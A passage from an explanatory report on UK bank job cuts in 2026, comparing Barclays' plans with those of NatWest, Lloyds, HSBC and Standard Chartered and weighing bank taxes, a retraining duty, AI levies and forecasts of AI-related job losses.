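Venkatakrishnan had argued against higher bank taxes while Healey's predecessor, Rachel Reeves, was chancellor. He said Britain needed growth and that banks were among the industries that fuel it, according to FStech's *Barclays boss warns Reeves on further bank tax increases*. The reasoning is that banks have to back their loans with capital, which they build up from profits after tax, so higher taxes leave them with less capital and may reduce their lending.

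This increase should have little effect on Barclays. The profit on which the bank pays the surcharge is not public, but if it were £4 billion a year, the extra 3% would cost £120 million a year, or £150 million over the 15 months. Barclays could cover that by cutting its planned payments to shareholders by about 2%, without reducing its lending. A 35% surcharge would cost the bank nearly £1.3 billion a year more, and the warning about lending would then deserve much more weight.

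In *Healey blinked on bank tax*, Green (2026) argues that households will feel the tax rise through mortgages, savings and pensions. A bank can pass on a tax by charging borrowers more, paying savers less or cutting the dividends that pension funds receive, but each pound of tax can be passed on in only one of these ways. Competition limits the first two, because smaller lenders with profits under the £100 million allowance pay no surcharge and have no new cost to pass on.

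The banks also worry that the tax increase will become permanent. William Chalmers, the finance chief of Lloyds, urged Healey to keep it temporary, and Lloyds called the increase "unhelpful" the day it reported that quarterly profit had nearly doubled, according to Ingham (2026) in *Lloyds calls bank tax rise ‘unhelpful’ as Q3 profit nearly doubles*. David Postings (2026), head of the banks' trade body, argues in *UK Finance chief* that taxes introduced for a temporary problem often outlast it. Norman (2026) reports in *Why the City isn't buying a 'time-limited' bank tax hike* that banks intend to keep fighting the increase.

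British governments have sometimes kept temporary taxes past their original end dates. The windfall tax on oil and gas producers began in 2022 and was due to end in December 2025, but governments extended it three times. The 50% tax on bankers' bonuses that began in December 2009 ended on schedule four months later.

The surcharge increase gives Barclays little reason to cut more jobs, because it will apply to only the first three months of 2028, the year for which the bank has set its 14% target. A permanent increase might lead managers to look for savings, since Barclays measures its return on tangible equity after tax and a cost of £120 million a year would lower that return by about 0.2 percentage points.

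### Would a higher profits tax protect jobs?

The surcharge on bank profits does very little to protect bank staff. Suppose a post costs Barclays £80,000 a year and software can do the same work for £30,000. Replacing the employee adds £50,000 to annual pre-tax profit. The bank keeps £36,000 of that at the old combined rate of 28%, £34,500 at the new 31%, and £20,000 at the 60% implied by the TUC's higher demand, so it gains from the replacement at all three rates.

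The revenue could pay for retraining or unemployment support for people who had lost their jobs, but Healey has committed it to energy bills.

### A duty to retrain

A legal duty to retrain would come closer to what Graham asked for. A large employer would have to offer someone training for another job before making them redundant. British law already provides a small part of this. Tribunals expect employers to look for suitable alternative work, and employees with two years' service can take reasonable paid time off to arrange training.

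Cost would probably not be the main obstacle to retraining at Barclays. Six months of training on full pay for someone who earns £60,000 would cost £30,000 in salary, plus perhaps £10,000 for the course. Training 1,000 British employees would cost £40 million, about 7% of the roughly £600 million that, according to 凤凰网, the bank is spending on this year's reorganisation. The bank would also save redundancy pay for everyone who stayed.

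Finding jobs for the affected staff is harder. If an operations centre has 2,000 staff and 5% leave each year, those 100 departures would create enough vacancies to offset a cut of 100 posts, but only if Barclays needs to fill the vacancies and the affected staff can learn the work. A payments clerk might retrain within months to handle complaints or investigate fraud. For an experienced developer, the available job could easily pay much less, and many would rather take redundancy pay and move to another employer.

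A British duty to train staff wouldn't cover the posts in India, and it would make redundancies in Britain more expensive, which would give the bank another reason to hire abroad. An employer could also comply by offering everyone a short online course. The duty would be harder to evade if employers had to report how many of the people they trained still worked for them a year later.

### A tax on replacing staff with AI

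Another approach is to charge companies a levy when they replace people with AI. One argument for this is that it could remove the tax advantage software has over employees. For an employee on £60,000, Barclays pays about £8,250 a year in employer's National Insurance, a payroll tax of 15% on earnings above £5,000. It pays nothing comparable on software that does the same job.

The main objection to a levy is that someone would have to decide which posts AI had replaced. At £20,000 per post, Barclays would owe £4 million if AI accounted for 200 of its British cuts and £20 million if it accounted for 1,000. The bank would hold most of the evidence. Venkatakrishnan attributes most of the cuts to better data and simpler processes, an account that would lower the bill and that the tax office would struggle to disprove. Companies that now exaggerate the part AI plays in their cuts would start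 to play it down.

The government could avoid that question by taxing the use of AI, but the tax would be a poor match for the jobs lost. Barclays might owe a lot of tax on Copilot, which nearly all its staff have but which saves each user little time. It could owe much less on a coding tool with far fewer users that led to more job cuts. The tax could also fall on the models that banks use to catch card fraud.

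A levy on every redundancy, whatever the cause, would be much easier to collect. Barclays could still avoid much of it by not replacing people who leave, which would be gentler on existing staff. But if AI mainly reduces the hiring of young people, as the American payroll data suggest, the levy would miss most of AI's effect on jobs and might make employers more cautious about hiring graduates.

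## How other UK banks' job plans compare

Among Britain's five largest banks, Barclays plans the most job cuts in a single year. Standard Chartered plans to cut more jobs in total, but over more than four years. NatWest has reported cuts it has already made, HSBC is consulting staff in one part of its British business, and Lloyds has a cost target but no jobs target.

| Bank | Posts | Share of all staff | Period | Jobs affected | What the bank says about AI | Status |
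|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | about 5,000 | 5.4% | 2026 | mainly support functions | one factor among several, and the reason for fewer developers | target, with 1,000 gone by June |
| NatWest | 1,400 | just over 2% | January to September 2026 | no breakdown | it is changing roles | completed |
| Lloyds | no figure | unknown | plan to 2030 | no breakdown | it will help to cut £2bn of costs | cost target only |
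| HSBC (UK wealth unit) | no figure, but hundreds of staff affected | well under 1% | no date | managers, specialists, financial advisers | it will destroy some jobs and create others | proposal under consultation |
| Standard Chartered | about 8,000 | 8% to 10% | by 2030 | corporate functions | it will replace some "lower-value human capital" | target |

The share for NatWest assumes a workforce of roughly 60,000.

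### NatWest's 1,400 posts

NatWest cut 1,000 of the 1,400 posts in the third quarter, according to Share Talk's *NatWest cuts 1,000 jobs in three months as AI transformation accelerates*, so 400 had gone in the first half. But Norman reports that about a quarter of the cuts came from the sale of Mentor, a consultancy service, and that the figures leave out Evelyn Partners, a wealth manager that NatWest bought.

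When a British company sells a business, the employees normally transfer to the buyer. Mentor's consultants probably still have the same jobs under a new employer, so NatWest's staff count fell without jobs being cut, and AI played no part in the fall.

It is unclear whether the quarter refers to the 1,000 posts or the 1,400. The table shows both possibilities, assuming that all the Mentor staff left in the third quarter.

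| | A quarter of 1,000 | A quarter of 1,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that went with Mentor | 250 | 350 |
| Other cuts, third quarter | 750 | 650 |
| Other cuts, January to September | 1,150 | 1,050 |

The pace of NatWest's job cuts more than tripled, from about 15 posts a week in the first half to between 50 and 58 a week in the third quarter, not counting Mentor. Barclays' cuts sped up by a similar factor.

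NatWest also gained staff by buying Evelyn Partners. Morningstar's *NatWest Earnings Boosted by Higher Net Interest Income* (2026) reports that the deal had already lifted the bank's income in the third quarter, so Evelyn's staff were on the payroll by then. If Evelyn had more than 1,400 staff, which is plausible for a firm that NatWest Group (2026) valued at £2.2 billion, NatWest employed more people in September than in January.

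The figure of 1,400 includes the effect of selling Mentor but not of buying Evelyn, which makes NatWest's reduction look larger. Leaving Evelyn out makes sense when measuring how many people NatWest's existing business needs, but Mentor should then be left out too. That gives a reduction of 1,050 to 1,150, which is a better match for Barclays' 5,000.

NatWest's chief executive, Paul Thwaite, said in June that AI would change the workforce but did not say whether it would reduce headcount, according to PYMNTS's *NatWest CEO Says AI Will Take Over Some Existing Banking Roles* (2026). When the bank disclosed 1,000 further job cuts on 30 October, he would not say whether others would follow, according to BriefTea's *NatWest Cuts 1,000 More Jobs in AI Efficiency Drive*.

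NatWest's AI customer service assistant, Cora, has dealt with 52,000 credit card problems, Share Talk reports. This is one of the few measures of AI's work at the bank. If each problem would have taken an employee ten minutes, Cora has saved about 8,700 hours, or the yearly work of five or six people. At half an hour each, it would be about 16 people. Those savings account for very little of a cut of over 1,000 posts, but NatWest also uses AI for administration and fraud detection, which could matter much more.

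### Standard Chartered's plan for 2030

Standard Chartered is based in London but does most of its business in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. In May 2026 it announced that by 2030 it would cut more than 15% of its roles in corporate functions, which are roughly what Barclays calls support functions. Marketing-Interactive's *Why StanChart’s 'lower-value human' layoffs became a PR problem* puts the cut at more than 8,000 jobs, which implies that around 53,000 people work in such roles. The bank has kept the target despite a public row; EconoTimes' *Volkswagen, Bosch, ZF and Standard Chartered Detail Workforce Plans* was still reporting it in mid-November.

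Standard Chartered's cuts will fall hardest on its back-office centres in Chennai, Bangalore, Kuala Lumpur and Warsaw, according to 凤凰网's *渣打CEO回应AI失业潮* (2026). Few of the 8,000 people are therefore likely to be in Britain, even though the bank is in the FTSE 100. Like Barclays, Standard Chartered is cutting jobs while business is good. Its first-quarter income was a record $5.9 billion, and its Hong Kong shares rose 2.5% on the day it announced the plan.

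The row began when Bill Winters, Standard Chartered's chief executive, denied that the bank was simply cutting costs. *From mild to wild* (Norman, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was replacing "in some cases, lower-value human capital" with what he called financial and investment capital. In practice, this means paying for software instead of salaries.

Halimah Yacob, a former president of Singapore, called the remark disturbing. Winters apologised to colleagues for the upset. Hong Kong's banking regulator asked Standard Chartered whether it was using AI as a cover for redundancies, 凤凰网 reports. Unite later voiced the same suspicion about Barclays.

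He has since been more reassuring. In October he stressed the value of human judgment in an interview for CNA's *Standard Chartered CEO calls for AI guardrails* (2026). In November he told a conference in Hong Kong that the bank has about 100,000 staff, roughly as many as when he joined 11 years ago. He said automation had removed about 25,000 posts in that time and the bank had created others in their place.

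Those 25,000 posts work out at about 2,300 a year. The new plan would remove 8,000 between May 2026 and the end of 2030, or about 1,700 a year. If "by 2030" means the start of that year, the rate is about 2,200. So on Winters's figures, the plan that caused alarm would remove posts no faster than automation has at the bank over the past decade.

Standard Chartered may again create as many posts as it removes. Its target covers only corporate functions, so the bank could meet the target and still employ 100,000 people by hiring more relationship managers or software engineers. But a clerk in Chennai whose post was removed would have to qualify for one of the new jobs and might have to move to get it.

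The bank also wants its income per employee to rise by about 20% by 2028. If income grows by 20%, it can reach that target without reducing its headcount. If income grows by 10%, it would need about 8% fewer staff, a reduction close to the 8,000.

Winters's total of 100,000 is probably too high. Standard Chartered has counted closer to 80,000 employees in recent years, so he may have been including contractors. With a workforce of 80,000, the plan removes 10% of it instead of 8%.

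### HSBC's financial advisers

HSBC's proposal covers few people but could cut a far larger share of their jobs. The bank is consulting on changes that could halve the management and specialist roles in its UK wealth business and remove up to 70% of its financial advisers there, according to Norman's (2026) *HSBC set to axe UK wealth jobs as AI takes hold*, which follows a *Financial Times* story.

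HSBC doesn't disclose how many people work in the unit, but the changes affect hundreds of managers and advisers. If the unit had, for example, 200 managers and specialists and 400 advisers, the bank would cut 100 of the first group and up to 280 of the second. That total of up to 380 posts would be about 1% of its UK staff, which Norman puts at up to 35,000, and 0.2% of the roughly 200,000 people it employs worldwide. Barclays' 5% cut would be about 13 times as many posts, even though HSBC would cut up to 70% of the unit's advisers.

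AI may not be the main cause. A financial adviser collects details of a client's income, savings and pensions, works out how much risk the client can bear, and writes a report recommending investments. AI can take the notes and draft the report, so each adviser could see more clients. But in April 2026 British regulators introduced a lighter service called targeted support, which lets a firm suggest a product to a group of similar customers without advising each one. A bank that moves its less wealthy clients to this service needs fewer advisers even if it makes little use of AI.

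Georges Elhedery, HSBC's chief executive, told an investor event in May that "generative AI will destroy certain jobs and will create new jobs" and that he needed 200,000 colleagues with him on the journey. He added that "however many will be left at the end of the journey isn't the problem". He did not say how many jobs would go or when.

HSBC ranks first in Britain and 11th in the world on the Evident AI index, which compares banks' AI capabilities. If skill with AI determined job cuts, HSBC should have announced the largest reduction of the five banks, but it has not. Its published savings from AI are also modest so far. *HSBC targets $100m in savings with Google Cloud AI tie-up* (Norman, 2026) reports a target of $100m, which would cover only about 830 posts at $120,000 each, even if all of it came from wages.

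### Lloyds' £2 billion

Lloyds, which does nearly all its business in Britain, set out plans in July to cut £2 billion of costs using AI, but was reluctant to say whether this would mean more job cuts (Norman, *‘It’s going to impact work’*, 2026). AI has a key role in the bank's new strategy, which runs to 2030 (PYMNTS, *Lloyds Banking Group Mobilizes 800 AI Models to Slash Costs*, 2026). The bank is also creating more than 1,000 AI-related jobs while it closes branches (IBTimes UK, *Lloyds Banking Group Builds 1,000 AI Jobs*, 2026).

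A cost target gives only a rough idea of how many jobs are at risk. The table assumes that each post costs £90,000 a year, as in the middle case for Barclays.

| Share of the £2bn that comes from cutting posts | Posts cut |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 2,200 |
| 25% | about 5,600 |
| 50% | about 11,100 |

Lloyds employs a little over 60,000 people, so the job losses in these cases would range from under 4% to more than a sixth of its workforce. In the first case, the 1,000 new AI jobs would offset nearly half the losses.

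Lloyds has less reason than Barclays to cut jobs quickly. In its *2026 Q3 Interim Management Statement* (Lloyds Banking Group, 2026), the bank expects costs to stay below 50% of income this year, while Barclays is on course for nearly 60%. Part of that gap comes from Barclays' investment bank, since trading and advising on deals cost more to run than lending and taking deposits. Even so, Barclays has promised shareholders a lower ratio, and Lloyds' pre-tax profit for the first nine months was 42% higher than a year earlier.

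### Why the figures are hard to compare

Barclays' 5,000 appears to be a count of posts removed, because the bank described it as a number of reductions. NatWest's 1,400 is the fall in its total staff, after counting new hires. Thwaite says NatWest is creating jobs in AI, so it has probably removed more than 1,400 posts, and the gap between the two banks' cuts may be smaller than the difference between these figures.

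The percentage of jobs a bank is cutting depends on which staff it counts. Standard Chartered's 15% cut applies to corporate functions and equals 8% to 10% of its whole staff. Barclays has not said how many people work in its support functions. If the number were 45,000, and 3,000 of the cuts fell there, Barclays would lose 6.7% of its support staff in one year, compared with roughly 3% a year at Standard Chartered.

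Some counts also include people who are not permanent employees. DBS, the Singaporean bank, announced last year that AI would help it cut its workforce by about 10% over three years. It said the cuts would fall on contract and temporary staff as their projects ended. Barclays' 5,000 would exclude many such workers, so the bank's total reduction in labour may be larger.

The figures also differ in how firm they are. NatWest's posts have gone. Barclays' year-end staff total will give a rough check on its target within months. HSBC could still change its proposal during consultation. Standard Chartered has until 2030 to carry out its plan, which a different chief executive or a bad recession could easily alter.

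### Is Barclays unusual?

Converting the plans to yearly rates removes one of these differences. The table leaves out Lloyds and HSBC because neither has published how many posts it will cut. It adds the American bank Citi, which is due to finish cutting 20,000 posts by the end of 2026. Citi had about 240,000 staff when it announced the plan in January 2024.

| Plan | Posts a year | Share of staff a year |
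|---|---|---|
| Barclays, 2026 | 5,000 | 5.4% |
| Barclays, if it cuts nothing more before the end of 2028 | 1,700 | 1.8% |
| NatWest, January to September, without Mentor | 1,400 to 1,530 | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Standard Chartered, May 2026 to the end of 2030 | 1,700 | 1.7% to 2.2% |
| Citi, 2024 to 2026 | 6,700 | 2.8% |

In 2026 Barclays is cutting jobs about twice as fast as any of the others. But a one-year plan tends to look fast beside one that covers several years, because banks usually cut more in some years than in others. Barclays' savings programme runs from 2026 to 2028. If the bank cuts no more jobs after December, its average annual rate over the programme would be at the low end of the table. That seems unlikely given the £1.1 billion it wants to save in 2027, though the jobs already cut will provide part of that saving.

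NatWest was cutting jobs faster by the autumn. At its third-quarter pace, excluding Mentor, it would lose 2,600 to 3,000 posts in a year, or 4% to 5% of its staff. Barclays' pace had risen too, and its 4,000 cuts in the second half are equivalent to 8.6% of its staff a year.

The number of posts is not unusual. Citi's programme is four times as large, and Barclays itself cut 5,000 jobs in 2023.

Barclays has been more open about its job cuts than most of its rivals. It gave a number and a deadline only weeks away, and Cross named developers as an occupation that was shrinking because of AI, though the bank has not said how many of them are leaving. NatWest published its number after the cuts had been made, and Lloyds and HSBC have not given one. Standard Chartered also announced a number and a deadline, and Winters was blunter than anyone at Barclays about replacing people with technology.

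The reaction to Winters may have affected how other bank chiefs talk about AI. Venkatakrishnan described AI as icing five months after Winters had to apologise. He may well have meant it, since he had been making a similar point about data and systems since February. But after May, every bank chief had a good reason to avoid saying that AI was replacing people, so their descriptions of its role as modest are weaker evidence than they would otherwise be.

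### What forecasters expect

The most quoted forecast for European bank jobs comes from the American investment bank Morgan Stanley. 凤凰网 gives it as more than 200,000 jobs lost over five years as AI spreads, which was about 10% of the staff of the 35 large banks in the original analysis. By June, Morgan Stanley had doubled its forecast, and Norman reports the new one under a heading that puts up to 20% of the sector at risk. The 200,000 figure still circulating in November is therefore probably the old one.

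In January 2025, Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company Bloomberg, published a similar-sounding estimate that global banks would cut up to 200,000 jobs over three to five years. It based this on a survey of 93 technology chiefs at banks, who expected a net reduction in jobs of 3% on average.

| Forecast | Banks covered | Period | Share of posts lost | Same share at Barclays |
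|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, original | large European banks | five years | about 10% | 9,300 |
| Morgan Stanley, revised | European banks | probably the same | up to 20% | up to 18,600 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | large banks worldwide | three to five years | 3% | 2,800 |

Both forecasts are for 200,000 job losses, but that number would be three times as severe for the European banks as for the much larger global group.

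Each forecast depends on how much more work an employee can do with AI and on how much more work the bank will have. To do the same work with 10% fewer people, a bank needs each remaining employee to do 11% more, and with 20% fewer people, 25% more. If the bank's business also grows by 10%, these figures rise to 22% and 38%. To reach Morgan Stanley's higher figure, banks would therefore need either very large gains from AI or almost no growth. Branch closures, which began long before banks had chatbots, can make up some of the difference.

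As a share of staff, Barclays' 5,000 cuts in a single year already exceed the 3% that the technology chiefs expected over three to five years, and are more than half the 10% that Morgan Stanley originally forecast. But those forecasts covered only the effect of AI, which probably explains only a minority of Barclays' cuts. If AI accounted for 1,000 of the posts, for instance, that would be 1.1% of the bank's staff, well below the lowest forecast.

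Some bankers expect far fewer job losses. Norman describes a lunch in May at which the unnamed head of another large bank insisted to journalists that no jobs cull was coming and that he saw "no material effect". This is weak evidence, because he was speaking informally on the day of Standard Chartered's announcement and had good reason to keep his own staff calm. Winters's argument that new posts replace old ones is stronger, since he can point to 11 years in which this happened. It may become weaker if AI can also do much of the new work.

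Neither Will Howlett nor Russ Mould, the analysts who commented on Barclays' announcement, treated it as the start of a collapse in bank employment. But if Mould is right that banks have yet to make their big moves on AI, most of AI's effect on bank jobs is still to come, and the 2026 cuts are a poor guide to how large that effect will be.

Even the larger forecasts would not necessarily mean mass redundancies. Losing 10% of posts over five years is 2% a year. If 5% to 8% of a bank's staff resign or retire each year, the bank could make this cut by leaving between a quarter and two-fifths of those vacancies unfilled. A 20% cut would mean leaving between half and four-fifths unfilled. Most of the people affected would then be applicants the bank did not hire, and they would not appear in announcements like Barclays'.
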